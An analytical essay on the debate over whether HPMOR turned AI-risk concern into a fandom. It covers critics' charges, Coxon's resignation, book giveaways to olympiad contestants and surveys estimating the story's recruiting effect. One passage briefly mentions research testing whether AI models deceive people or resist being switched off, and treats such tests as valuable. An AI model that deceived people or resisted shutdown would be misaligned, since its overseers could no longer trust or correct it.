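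The reporter admitted not having read HPMOR ("I have not read it and cannot even attempt to summarize it"), and the article describes it inaccurately. It says that artificial intelligence exists in the story's world, which is true only if talking enchanted objects count. It also says that Yudkowsky wrote the story "explicitly as a recruiting tool". In *Hero Licensing*, a dialogue in which he appears as a character, Yudkowsky explains that he was stuck on a non-fiction book about rationality and started the story to see whether he could write anything faster. He did want it to teach people, so the article isn't entirely wrong, but the motive he describes is much less calculated.

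A critic can do better by reading the fan fiction. Anthea starts with the first chapter in *A Podcast of Very Low Probability* and promises to explain "the Harry Potter fanfic that created the modern world". The first episode's notes mention "a surprising level of empathy" for Harry's aunt Petunia.

### After Coxon's resignation

The fandom charge reached a much larger audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September, two months before he would have received his shares, and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen his posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to have the aims their makers intend), backed him. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic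 researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan yet.

Ian Duncan, a software engineer who had lived in the Bay Area, wrote his long essay for the many people who were hearing all this for the first time and wanted to know who was saying it. He begins with the resignation, then goes back to a ceremony in December 2025, when nearly five hundred people gathered in a Berkeley music hall to mark the winter solstice and contemplate the end of humanity. A band and a choir of twenty-eight performed. As the chandeliers went out one by one, the organiser, Raymond Arnold, told the room, "I don't think we're gonna make it." Some of the people there worked for organisations trying to build AI or contain it. Duncan says that this subculture looks like "a fandom with unusually dorky literary preferences" from outside Silicon Valley, but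 that it has real power inside the industry.

In his section on HPMOR, "The gospel according to Harry Potter", Duncan argues that the story attracted people who found Yudkowsky's essays too dry, and that it flattered them. In his account, Harry is how they remember themselves at eleven, gifted and nearly always right, among people who can't keep up. He thinks the book gave its readers a vocabulary, a type of person to become and a theory of what clever people owe the world, though he stops short of calling it scripture. The section reached Chinese readers within days in Huxiu's abridged translation, *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026).

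That theory is "heroic responsibility". Harry tells Hermione that whatever goes wrong is your fault if you could have prevented it, and that following the rules or assuming somebody else will act is no excuse. Hermione objects that this leaves other people little room to decide things. Duncan thinks the story never properly answers her.

He has picked the right passage, because it suggests how a novel could distort someone's judgement without mentioning AI. A reader who badly wants to save the world needs it to be in danger, and so may examine a prediction of catastrophe less strictly than a prediction that everything will be fine. But heroic responsibility is about acting on a danger one already believes in, and it would apply equally to malaria or nuclear war. It may help explain why someone would give up valuable shares over AI, but not why they thought AI was dangerous in the first place.

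Fans noticed the problem too. In one online discussion, a reader complained that heroic responsibility has no limit, so nobody could live up to it and people would drive themselves mad trying. Another defended Harry, saying he had good reason to distrust the teachers he was supposed to rely on. Others were disappointed in Hermione and thought Yudkowsky expected less of his female characters than of his male ones.

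Duncan's comparison of Yudkowsky with L. Ron Hubbard is less convincing. Hubbard was a science fiction novelist before he founded Scientology, but Yudkowsky's institute existed long before he wrote HPMOR.

Duncan's best argument is about the community as a whole. In Huxiu's version, he writes that a group formed to overcome irrationality will gradually start to treat membership as proof that a person has overcome it. Membership becomes evidence of good judgement, the quality members admire most in one another. If he is right, the group has a serious problem, because newcomers who doubt its conclusions will seem not to have learned to think yet.

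The blogger Scott Alexander had answered a similar accusation years earlier. In Slate Star Codex's *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls*, he admits that the early community resembled older movements that trusted too much in reason, but points out that he had reviewed a series of books on how those movements went wrong. He also says that members don't believe they have achieved perfect rationality, and that they keep trying to get people to call them "aspiring rationalists". This is a fair reply to the charge that members have never considered the danger, though Duncan could answer that reading about other people's blind spots can make readers feel they have none themselves.

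Members' public conduct is better evidence. The Effective Altruism Forum post that attacked Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster came from within these circles, and its author later criticised the post too. Pinker recounts that in the autumn of 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate over AI with money at stake. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. A closed fandom wouldn't seek out its best-known opponents. But fans do argue among themselves, usually without doubting that the subject deserves the attention.

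Duncan describes "a social scene" in which friendships, love affairs and funding run through the organisations that want a say in regulating AI, but he doesn't allege a conspiracy. He later wrote, in *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026), that the September essay "was about the messengers". According to Huxiu's summary, he proposes compulsory declarations of interests, independent replication of results and outside supervision. These measures would be sensible even if every warning about AI were correct. They would matter more in that case, because a mistake by a small circle of friends would do far more harm.

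### Coxon's earlier ties

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) looked into Coxon himself. Goertzel was once director of research at Yudkowsky's institute and has long disagreed with Yudkowsky about the danger of AI. He says he at first took Coxon's resignation more or less at face value, as the story of a programmer who became alarmed by his own work.

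Goertzel and his son found that Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House in 2021. Newspeak House is a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. In 2022, before working on large models, Coxon reportedly won a scholarship from a foundation that is one of the movement's main funders. One research group put the award at $20,159, though Goertzel calls the figure "online gossip". He also notes that 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, had for years advised people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. Coxon told TIME that he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027". Goertzel concludes that Coxon was an activist who entered the industry and then chose his moment, with help from a network that knows how to manage the media.

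The evidence supports the first half of this claim much better than the second. If the scholarship is real, Coxon was probably worried about AI before he had trained a large model, which would mean his fear wasn't purely a reaction to what he saw at work. But a fellowship and a scholarship four or five years earlier don't show that anyone planned his resignation with him. Goertzel thinks the fear "seems heartfelt" and that Coxon is "the real thing technically". People who worry about a technology have a reason to work on it, just as people who worry about disease become doctors. After three years on the inside, Coxon could have concluded that his fears were overblown, and he didn't. This is some evidence for those fears, though weaker than if he had arrived as a sceptic.

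None of these ties involves Harry Potter. Goertzel's case is about grants and careers, and would be the same if Coxon had never heard of HPMOR.

### The rest of the wave

Other critics joined in, including Ed Zitron, whose *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands* (2026) came out on 14 September. That month his podcast, *Better Offline*, also featured the astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker and the computer scientist Cal Newport. On 22 September Becker interviewed Newport on his own show, *Dreaming Against The Machine*, in *The Myth of AI Doom, with Cal Newport* (2026). They discussed where fears of AI doom come from and how to "shift the narrative around AI".

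Faine Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, asks readers to imagine that America had handled drones the way it has handled AI. In this scenario, America pays bloggers instead of aviation experts to study the danger that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people, while real drones crash into passenger jets. The bloggers live in the same group houses as the drone companies' staff and go to the same parties. Greenwood says that AI safety researchers and AI companies' employees really do share houses and parties like this, and that they read the same "Harry Potter-themed parables".

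The comparison to dogs with thumbs is funny, but it depends on assuming the point in dispute. Nobody is spending billions of dollars to give dogs thumbs, while several companies are openly trying to build superintelligence. Greenwood's worry about oversight doesn't depend on the comparison, because inspectors shouldn't live with the people they inspect, whatever either of them likes to read.

Several writers also made the charge against AI enthusiasts. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, applies it to investors who value companies on the promise of a godlike AI. Kleske (2026), in *Rationalists*, says that the people building the most powerful systems "share an origin story" in the rationalist movement. Two months before the resignation, West Coast Stat Views (2026), in *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein*, called the quarrel between AI's optimists and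 its doomsters "sectarian", because both expect enormous changes soon. If these writers are right, the group shares a belief that AI will be extremely powerful. Its members have drawn opposite conclusions from that belief about whether to build it.

### What the agreement is worth

The fandom charge contains a sound point about evidence, and statisticians have a formula for it. Suppose that *n* people each estimate the risk from AI, that their errors are typically of the same size, and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that everyone makes the same mistake. The average of their estimates is then only as reliable as the average from this many independent people:

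n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A hundred people whose opinions are uncorrelated count as a hundred independent opinions. If the correlation between any two people's opinions is 0.1, the hundred count as about nine, and if it is 0.5, as about two. Adding another thousand people from the same forum would barely change that last figure. Someone who is impressed by how many rationalists fear AI should therefore be much less impressed after learning that they all read the same essays.

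Nobody has measured ρ for people who worry about AI. Their estimates vary a good deal. Pinker reports that Alexander puts the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Arnold, the solstice organiser, puts the chance of a catastrophe above one half, according to Duncan, and Yudkowsky is close to certain. These people clearly aren't copying a number, but their estimates could all be too high for the same reason, and the differences between them wouldn't reveal it.

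The usual reply is that every technical field has shared books and jokes, and that these don't make it a fandom. Murray Gell-Mann took the spelling of "quark" from *Finnegans Wake*, and the programming language Python is named after Monty Python. People who build AI have favourite novels too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, about a society run by benevolent superintelligent machines, "formative".

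This shows that in-jokes are harmless. Physicists all learn from similar textbooks, so their errors could easily be correlated too, but experiments catch many of those errors. AI forecasters lack this check, because nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Researchers can run smaller tests, such as checking whether today's models deceive people or resist being switched off. These tests are the field's best protection against its own shared assumptions, which is a reason to want more papers like the one Bender calls disguised fan fiction.

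Agreement among the critics also counts for less, because they appear on one another's podcasts and have similar views of Silicon Valley. If five of them call AI risk a cult, those are not five independent findings.

The charge applies much less to people who came to worry about AI in other ways, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who spent decades building neural networks before he began warning about them. Gyges answers that everyone in AI safety outside the Berkeley core is "in effect, a smokescreen" for it. On that view, no outsider's agreement could ever count in the group's favour, so a critic who accepts the view has also stopped looking at evidence.

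Gyges also quotes Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee who holds both opinions. In September, Roon wrote that Yudkowsky's circle were too deep in "their sex cult and their high horse" to see how hard they had made it to take them seriously. In the next post, Roon called Yudkowsky one of the most powerful philosophers of the century and added, "when he says something I take it quite seriously."

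## The case for the story as recruitment, and the dispute over buying copies

Ian Duncan complained that HPMOR drew clever young people into a subculture preoccupied with AI. The story's defenders agree that it did, and they are glad. They argue that if advanced AI could kill everyone and few people are working on the problem, a book that brings in talented people is very valuable, even if it is about wizards.

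### Scott Alexander's change of mind

When Yudkowsky started his Harry Potter fan fiction, Scott Alexander and many others gently suggested that he might have better things to do. Alexander recalls that Yudkowsky was then "approximately the only person working full-time on humanity's most pressing problem". He took the criticism back in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, published on 11 September 2025, a few days before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. Yudkowsky "proved us wronger than anyone has ever been wrong before", he writes. Hundreds of thousands of people read the story, and by Alexander's account it won over "a substantial percent of the world's smartest STEM undergrads". He still meets MIT students who work on AI safety. When he asks them why in public, they mention their advisor, but later, in private, they admit it was the fan fiction.

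Alexander guesses that HPMOR brought Yudkowsky "a few billion dollars in free labor", valuing each recruit at what Sam Altman or Mark Zuckerberg would pay for an AI genius. At $10 million a year, for example, $3 billion pays for 300 years of work, or thirty people for ten years each. Thirty people doesn't sound absurd for a book with that many readers. The salary is harder to accept, because AI companies pay that much to people who help them build products, and few safety researchers could earn it. At $200,000 a year, the same 300 years would be worth $60 million, still a large return on a free novel.

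Alexander belongs to the rationalist community, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he does disagree with Yudkowsky. In the same review he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 25%, much lower than Yudkowsky's figure, and describes the book's main scenario as "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". He is also admitting a mistake, which people rarely do without reason.

His evidence, though, comes from conversations with people who were already in AI safety. He is much less likely to hear from someone who loved the story and went into another field, and he can't tell which of the MIT students would have found AI safety anyway. But if students are embarrassed to credit a Harry Potter story in front of others, public accounts of how researchers got started will understate its influence.

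Alexander's complaint about the quality of arguments against AI risk may partly explain why a novel would work on people whom papers hadn't reached. Some people tell him that one past prediction failed, so predictions always fail. Others say that nobody may warn of a disaster without a precise mathematical model of it, then worry about something else for which they have no model. An author can't rebut every bad argument in advance. He can give up or, as Alexander says Yudkowsky did, "take a several year break to teach people epistemology 101", meaning the basics of how we know things. A reader who has learned from Harry how to weigh evidence might give the case for AI risk a fairer hearing.

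### Whether Yudkowsky wrote it to recruit

Alexander writes as if Yudkowsky began the story to help AI safety, and 404 Media says outright that he wrote it as a recruiting tool. Yudkowsky's later accounts of how the story began contradict both.

Yudkowsky (2015) left an earlier clue in *Author's Note 119*, posted four days before the last chapter. Looking back on the period when the writing went well, he called the story "a wacky fanfiction I was doing in my downtime". He had written 365,000 words in nine months while working on other things. He slowed down badly after chapter 63, partly because he had started trying to live up to readers who praised the story as great literature. He said his "real work" was on AI, and he wanted any future fiction to stop taking time from it.

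But further down the same note, Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine him briefly explaining why a Harry Potter story "would be a good way to recruit International Mathematical Olympiadists", who compete in the yearly world championship for school-age mathematicians. He gives this as an example of a plan that sounds mad unless you have an hour to hear the reasoning.

By 2015 he thought of the story as recruitment and knew whom he wanted to recruit, but this doesn't show that he had the plan in 2010. He may have started the story for fun and seen its use for recruitment only after mathematicians kept writing to him about it. 404 Media was probably wrong about why he began, but his own words support the claim that he came to see the story as a way to recruit people.

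### From reader to recruit

The route from the story to a job had several stages, starting with the website. The main menu of hpmor.com links to CFAR, the training organisation, alongside the fan art and the notes on the science. Readers could also sign up for notices of new chapters, and Yudkowsky wrote to them directly in his author's notes between chapters.

Yudkowsky had sought donations before, but in his March 2015 note, titled "Shameless Blegging" (begging on a blog), he sought staff. He first said he hoped readers would nominate HPMOR for a Hugo, the main award in science fiction, and asked whether anybody could put him in touch with J. K. Rowling or Daniel Radcliffe about printing the book for charity. He then wrote that MIRI, his own institute, was "looking for at least one new executive" who could start and run complicated projects unsupervised. Elon Musk had recently committed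 $10 million to another organisation for research on making AI turn out well. Yudkowsky wrote that with this money coming into the field, MIRI was "very much looking for competent mathematicians", and he linked to its research page.

The job advertisement was unusual but well timed. Some of Yudkowsky's readers had been refreshing the page in the hope of a new chapter, and they had stuck with more than a hundred chapters of puzzles about evidence and inference. They were a reasonable audience for an employer who wanted people who enjoy hard abstract problems. The advertisement contained no argument that AI was dangerous, so a curious reader had to look for one on MIRI's site or in Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong.

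Readers of the essays might go on to attend a workshop. Oliver Habryka, who worked on LessWrong and helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund, reviewed CFAR's workshops in the fund's *April 2019* (2019), an account of that spring's grants. He credited them with moving many people from "passive membership" of the community to close ties with others working on threats to humanity's survival. He also noted that CFAR's support for LessWrong technically made him its employee. By then CFAR and MIRI were also running workshops together for programmers. Habryka worried that all of CFAR's founders had left and that the remaining staff seemed less keen on the introductory workshops, but the fund still gave CFAR $150,000.

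In the Long-Term Future Fund record, Habryka also explains why he thought training in reasoning mattered so much for AI. The early arguments about AI risk were "hard to test with experiments", so they could catch on only among people used to judging a long argument by its logic. This should make an outsider slightly uneasy, because people who have learned to accept arguments without experiments may accept some bad ones. Harry's lessons in HPMOR are mostly a protection against that. He tells Hermione to look for tests that could prove her wrong, and a reader who took the advice seriously would apply it to Yudkowsky's arguments too.

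Most readers must have dropped out somewhere along this route. Those who reached the end had also read the essays, made friends and perhaps taken a course. They can truthfully say the story brought them in, but the essays may have done more to persuade them.

### The $28,000 recommendation

Until 2019, the story's defenders could say it cost charitable donors nothing, since people read it for free online. That spring, the fund's managers recommended spending $28,000 on printed copies.

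Mikhail Yagudin had applied on behalf of EA Russia, a group of effective altruists. The organisers of the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 IMO in St Petersburg had agreed informally to give HPMOR as a prize if he could find the money. Yagudin planned to add a leaflet by CFAR about rationality and effective altruism. The title of the application mentioned "winners", but Habryka later clarified that the books were for everyone who qualified to compete, about 650 teenagers in all.

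Habryka began his recommendation by saying that a substantial number of the community's "top people" had joined after feeling a deep connection to HPMOR, and that many traced their approach to their work back to it. They included some of the people receiving grants in that round and some of those awarding them. Habryka meant this as evidence that the book works, and it is some evidence. But part of the committee was also judging a book that had changed their own lives, and people in that position tend to overestimate what it will do for a stranger.

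Habryka then explained what he thought the book teaches. Readers spend a long time following the thoughts of someone who forms hypotheses, makes predictions from them and drops those that fail. The characters need real findings about biased judgement, genetics and probability to work out what to do. Yudkowsky also planted enough clues for readers to solve the plot before the end, and many did. Habryka valued this last feature most. He thought that people rarely achieve much in the world unless they first believe they can understand it, and that a mystery with a fair solution gives them practice. He added that the characters care about humanity's long-term future and act on that concern.

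Habryka thought mathematics contestants were an ideal audience because they are very intelligent and, at 16 or 17, haven't yet chosen a university or a career. In the online discussion, another supporter cited a study by Agarwal and Gaule (2018), which found that IMO gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from America's ten best departments. Habryka also considered the risk of pressuring minors, but he was reassured that the books would go through the competitions' organisers, who had experience of looking after young contestants.

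He was least sure of the applicants. He didn't know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of the team. He relied on their links with two groups that had done similar work before: SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers, and the team that had printed HPMOR in Russian.

### The objections and Habryka's replies

When Habryka posted the recommendations on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that the grant "feels right but lacks evidence and careful analysis", the two things effective altruists promise donors. He argued that books about effective altruism would be a much cheaper way to interest teenagers in it, and that the philosopher Peter Singer's TED talk on the subject was free. If the aim was to teach reasoning, he thought these teenagers were the people who needed it least. He also disliked the informal promises to organisers, and said that a newcomer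 who came across the grant would be "utterly disenchanted by the entire movement".

Yagudin dealt with the promises easily, since the organisers knew that the gift depended on finding a sponsor. He also doubted that the organisers he had contacted would have handed out the cheaper books, because they had read HPMOR and liked it. This is a good answer, because a cheaper book wouldn't reach olympiad participants if the organisers wouldn't distribute it.

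Other supporters replied that winning at mathematics and thinking well about the world are different skills. One had known students at Oxford who could calculate very well but had no idea how to apply the result to anything. Habryka agreed, having taken part in SPARC events that tried to teach olympiad contestants the thinking skills they lacked. The distinction is plausible, but it helps the supporters' case only if HPMOR teaches people to think well about the world, and nobody in the discussion had tested readers before and after they read it.

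Habryka said that trying to persuade high-school students to join the effective altruism movement would be "actively bad". He wanted them to think better and to think about the long-term future, and he cared much less whether they called themselves effective altruists.

He may well have meant it, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of the record. The first reason in his recommendation was that HPMOR had brought important people into the community. The application described the gift as a way for effective altruists or rationalists to "establish initial contact with about 650 gifted students". Yagudin said he had not approached the organisers as an effective altruist because he was "mindful of the reputational risks". The leaflet would have told the teenagers who was behind the gift, so this was hardly a secret. Still, if a gift is partly meant to introduce children to a movement, the adults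 in charge of them should be told so at the start.

The critic's best objection was a narrower one he made in reply. He said nobody had given a reason to think the books would achieve more than the alternatives at the same price, though he didn't claim they would achieve nothing. Habryka answered that his own reasoning was strong enough for people who knew the field, and that grantmakers shouldn't restrict themselves to evidence they can easily show to outsiders. Donors who share Habryka's judgement can accept this, but anyone else has to take it on trust that the books would achieve more than the alternatives.

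Several sympathetic readers suggested replacing the full set, which weighed about two kilograms by one estimate, with a booklet of the first 17 or so chapters and a link to the rest. A supporter of the full set replied that he had lent his own set to at least five people, and that perhaps one of them would have read the story from a link.

### What happened to the money

A private donor paid for these books, although people sometimes say that the Long-Term Future Fund did. The Fund's managers had recommended a $28,000 grant for them, but the donor stepped in while the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that had to approve the managers' recommendations, was still deciding. The totals confirm that the Fund did not pay. The managers originally recommended $923,150 in grants, and the Fund distributed $875,150. The $48,000 difference is the $28,000 for the books plus $20,000 for another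 recommendation that the Centre turned down.

A critic can still object to the recommendation, since the managers would have spent their donors' money this way if they had been able to. The sum was about 3% of the total they recommended in that round.

The pandemic then kept the 2020 contestants from travelling to St Petersburg, so the larger of the two prize-givings could not happen as planned.

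In *ACX Grants Followup Impact Market*, Alexander discussed a proposal to give copies of Yudkowsky's story to students in Bangalore. He thought a surprising number of people came into the community through the story, and said someone had calculated that handing it out was extremely cost-effective. He turned the proposal down anyway, because people had been angry the last time and "I hate when people get angry at me". He suggested that somebody else pay, and said he would consider reimbursing them if evidence showed it had worked.

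A small Indian project did go ahead. Its organiser reported on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, that he spent 118,740 rupees, or about $1,450. He gave out 15 books at an AI safety meetup in Bangalore and 101 at two technical institutes in Delhi, where he spoke about the risks of AI and described training programmes that students could join. His first copies cost around $5 each, though he wasn't happy with the quality. Because the students got the novel and the talk together, it would be very hard to say which was responsible if one of them now works on AI safety.

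### How many recruits would justify the price

The cost per copy in Yagudin's application is simple to work out:

$28,000 / 650 ≈ $43

Each contestant would get four hardback volumes, about 2,000 pages in total. Yagudin called $43 per set an upper limit. He expected sets for the girls' olympiad, which had about 200 contestants, to cost $34 to $40 each, and the larger order for the IMO to cost even less per set.

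Suppose a donor would pay *V* dollars for one recruit who would not have joined the field without the book. The gift is worth its cost if at least one in every *V*/43 contestants becomes such a recruit.

| Value of one recruit to the donor | Recruits needed from 650 copies | Needed rate |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2.8 | 1 in 230 |
| $30,000 | 0.9 | 1 in 700 |
| $100,000 | 0.3 | 1 in 2,300 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.03 | 1 in 23,000 |

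In the same round, the fund gave several individuals $30,000 each for research or study. By that standard, the books needed to produce about one extra researcher to justify their cost. A teenager would need years of training first but might then work in the field for decades, so a recruit who stays is probably worth more than $30,000.

Would 650 copies produce one? Say that a third of the contestants read the book, that one reader in a hundred ends up working on AI safety, and that half of those would have done so anyway. Then the expected number of recruits is

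650 × 1/3 × 1/100 × 1/2 ≈ 1.1

at about $26,000 each. If only one reader in a thousand ends up in the field, the price rises to about $260,000. These fractions are guesses, and Habryka had no measurements of them either. I.e. the grant looks like a bargain or a mediocre purchase depending on a number that was unknown in 2019.

The arithmetic also strengthens the critic's last point, since a $10 paperback about effective altruism would be as good a buy with less than a quarter of HPMOR's effect per copy. Quite possibly no such paperback has even that much effect, since few teenagers stay up all night reading one. But a fund could have tested this by giving out different books at different competitions and asking the contestants a few years later what they were doing.

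### The Russian edition

A much larger giveaway was already under way in Russia, and its organiser did collect some data. Mikhail Samin launched a campaign in 2018 to print HPMOR in Russian, and says it became the most successful crowdfunding campaign in the country's history. It raised 11 million rubles, according to prog.world's *We give the book “Harry Potter and the Methods of Rational Thinking”*, a translation of the campaign's offer to students. Samin printed 21,000 copies, each in three hardback volumes, and about 11,000 went to the campaign's backers.

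Samin had no connection with the 2019 grant. He has said that he was surprised to learn of it and that nobody coordinated with his team. If he is right, that removes one of Habryka's two reasons for trusting the applicants. Years later, a forum commenter confused the two projects and scolded Samin for taking $28,000 and failing to follow up. Samin explained that effective altruist money had not funded his printing.

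In December 2022 Samin began offering the remaining books to winners of international and Russian olympiads in mathematics, computer science and other sciences, who had to fill in a form to get one. prog.world lists recommendations from a literary critic, a coach of Moscow's mathematics team and a professor who runs a centre for deep learning, the method behind modern AI. The offer openly described the story as popularising critical thinking and effective altruism. Winners in mathematics and computer science could also request *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on keeping AI under control, and about 250 of the first 400 recipients did so.

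In *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, Samin hoped that gifted students would read the story, pass it to friends and pick up some of its values. Emails would then introduce them to career advice and effective altruism, and some would move into particular fields. He said most Russian effective altruists he knew of had come in through HPMOR, followed by Yudkowsky's essays. He was in a hurry because a new Russian law restricted mentions of LGBTQ people in books, and he wasn't sure the story would stay legal.

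In the first stage, about 1,500 winners had received the books by January 2025, including more than 60 medallists from the IMO and its equivalent in computer science. The second stage barely happened. In *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, Samin (2025) admitted that neither he nor anyone else had time to work with the winners. The only follow-up had been one email telling some recipients still at school about a fellowship, which a couple of them won. He asked for a Russian speaker who understood AI risk to go through the medallists and offer the promising ones a call.

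One commenter on *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* wrote, "This screams 'cult tactic' to me", and asked whether effective altruists were looking for good projects or for valuable people to help effective altruism. Samin was baffled and answered that if a problem might kill everyone, it makes sense to tell capable people about it and help those who decide to work on it.

Banks and universities also court olympiad medallists, and nobody calls them cults. These students had asked for the book and knew broadly what it was promoting. The commenter would have a stronger case if the callers had pressed 17-year-olds to change their plans, but the calls never took place.

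IMO medallists disagreed about the plan. One saw no value in sending the fan fiction to possible researchers and doubted that medallists were an especially useful audience. Another, who had come into AI safety partly through reading HPMOR ten years earlier, found the idea extremely reasonable.

In May 2026 the organisers reported in *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR* that more than half of the readers who rated the story gave it 10 out of 10. They had asked the AI model Claude to present the statistics, and warned that it might have got some other details wrong. About 5,500 copies were left, down from roughly 6,000 at the start of 2025, and at that rate the stock would last for more than a decade. The crowdfunded money had run out, so the organisers were paying for deliveries themselves. They were still asking for ideas about what to do with the readers.

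A top mark from more than half the respondents is impressive for any novel, and it refutes the idea that very able students would find this one childish. But the post doesn't give the number of respondents. If a fifth of 1,500 recipients answered, those who gave full marks could be as few as a tenth of everyone who got the book, and people who gave up after three chapters are the least likely to return a form. The recipients had also all requested the story, some after reading it online, so the ratings don't predict what contestants in Kyiv would have thought of fan fiction they hadn't requested.

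Most importantly, a person can love a novel without acting on it. To learn whether the giveaway recruited anyone, the organisers would have to ask the students what they work on now and compare their answers with those of similar winners who never got the book.

Samin has since bought 1,500 copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Russian and offered the book free by email to 1,700 olympiad winners who had received HPMOR. Within days he had shipped 173 copies and sent 43 e-books, so about one in eight had accepted. Those students were at least willing to read the argument that the novel leaves out.

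## How many researchers and donors the story brought in

Samin knows who received his books, but nobody tracked which of the hundreds of thousands of people who read HPMOR online went on to work on AI or fund that work. The closest thing to a count comes from surveys that other people ran for their own purposes. Each covers a different group, and none is a census of AI safety researchers.

### Open Philanthropy's survey

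In the autumn of 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded a lot of AI safety research, surveyed people about what had drawn them into "longtermist priority work", meaning work on problems that could shape humanity's distant future. Many of them worked on AI or planned to, but others had chosen to work on preventing pandemics or growing effective altruism, and a substantial number hadn't decided.

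The survey was by invitation only. The foundation asked well-connected people in each field to recommend others whose careers looked especially valuable. As a rough test, advisers should have been willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person they recommended from being shut out of the field. The foundation invited 242 people and 217 replied, a high response rate for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours, even with a $200 payment for completing it.

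Eli Rose describes the foundation's findings in *Introduction & Takeaways*. Rose read each person's "origin story" and tagged it with whatever first introduced them to effective altruism or to related ideas, such as rationality and Nick Bostrom's work on threats to humanity. Most stories got one tag, and about 15% got two or three.

Open Philanthropy explains the tags with an example in which a friend casually mentions HPMOR to someone who loves it, reads it all and ends up spending a lot of time on LessWrong. Rose credits HPMOR rather than the friend, because anyone could have played the friend's part, "while HPMOR has to be HPMOR". Rose concedes that the distinction may be "ill-advised and inconsistent". The distinction favours books over people, so the survey is unlikely to have undercounted HPMOR for this reason.

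Rose then compared the answers with those from a much larger survey of effective altruists in the same year, and found that a somewhat larger percentage of the foundation's group had come from LessWrong and HPMOR. In the larger survey, 8.2% had come through LessWrong, a category that included people who mentioned the story. The same share of 217 people would be 18. Rose also uses "somewhat" for the difference in personal contacts, who had introduced about 26% of the foundation's group and 16% of the larger one. If the gap for LessWrong and HPMOR was no bigger than that, the two together introduced roughly 20 to 40 of the 217.

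That is a sizeable share for one forum and one novel, but more than four-fifths of these people arrived some other way, such as through a friend, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours or a philosophy class.

### Yudkowsky's influence as a whole

A person's first encounter with an idea may matter much less than what they read later, so Open Philanthropy also asked respondents what had helped them most. It listed 34 organisations, writings and meeting places. It gave an item 1 point when a respondent said the item had slightly helped them do good, 3 points for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", and subtracted the same amounts for harm. It also counted how often people named each item as one of their biggest influences, both before and after they saw the list.

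Yudkowsky's works were among the seven strongest influences across these measures, along with Bostrom's and Peter Singer's writings, 80,000 Hours and a few others. Rose concluded that some individuals' writing had mattered as much to these people as entire organisations. This is good evidence that Yudkowsky is not a marginal figure in the field. But the foundation grouped his essays with his other writing, so a respondent who was influenced by the Sequences and had never read HPMOR would have raised the same score. Also, no item on the list got more than 10% of the points.

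People also aren't very reliable about what changed their lives. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth named one organisation or book as a top influence when answering freely, then ranked a different one above it once they saw the list. People asked whether something helped them can also easily answer whether they like it instead, and many people like HPMOR a great deal.

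The numbers are also small. CFAR was among the five most frequently named influences on one of the measures, but fewer than 16 people named it. The order could have changed if three or four of them had answered differently.

Two other features of the survey matter more for HPMOR, and one tends to understate the story's influence while the other tends to overstate it. First, the foundation wanted people whose promise it had noticed since the middle of 2017. Rose thinks that most of the influences they reported date from 2015 to 2018, whereas Yudkowsky published the story between 2010 and early 2015. The foundation would probably not have invited someone who read it in 2011 and was a well-known researcher by 2016, so the survey misses many of the people HPMOR is most likely to have recruited. Second, the advisers recommended people they knew, and some of them worked for organisations on the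 list. An AI safety researcher at a university who had never met an effective altruist was unlikely to be included, and was also unlikely to have come to the field through HPMOR.

The survey also covers only people who stayed, so it provides almost no information about readers who looked into the community and left, or who glanced at a Harry Potter story and never came back. Even the respondents were more likely to report bad feelings about the rationalist items on the list, and to say those items had harmed them, though some rationalist items scored well. Some of the people who left probably had worse complaints.

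### Who came to LessWrong through HPMOR

The LessWrong forum's annual surveys provide a more direct measure for its users, who could choose HPMOR as the way they had found the site.

| Year | Respondents | Came to LessWrong through HPMOR |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 196 (18.0%) |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 262 (22.1%) |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 400 (24.4%) |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 385 (25.6%) |

By 2014, more of the forum's survey respondents had come through HPMOR than through friends (13.2%) or Yudkowsky's previous blog (14.0%). Only links from other websites had brought in more. This is the clearest evidence that HPMOR recruited people.

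The four counts can't be added up to get 1,243 recruits, because many people took the survey more than once. About half of the 2014 respondents had taken an earlier one. Many more people had also read the story than had found LessWrong through it. According to *2014 Survey Results*, 897 people had finished all the chapters published so far. Even if all 385 who came through HPMOR were among them, the other 512 had found LessWrong some other way. A researcher who says they love the story may well have done so too.

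It is also a long way from LessWrong to a career in AI safety. In 2014 over a third of the respondents read the forum without having an account. Only 42 people, or 2.8%, worked on AI in any capacity. If the people who came through HPMOR were typical, about 11 of them did:

385 × 0.028 ≈ 11

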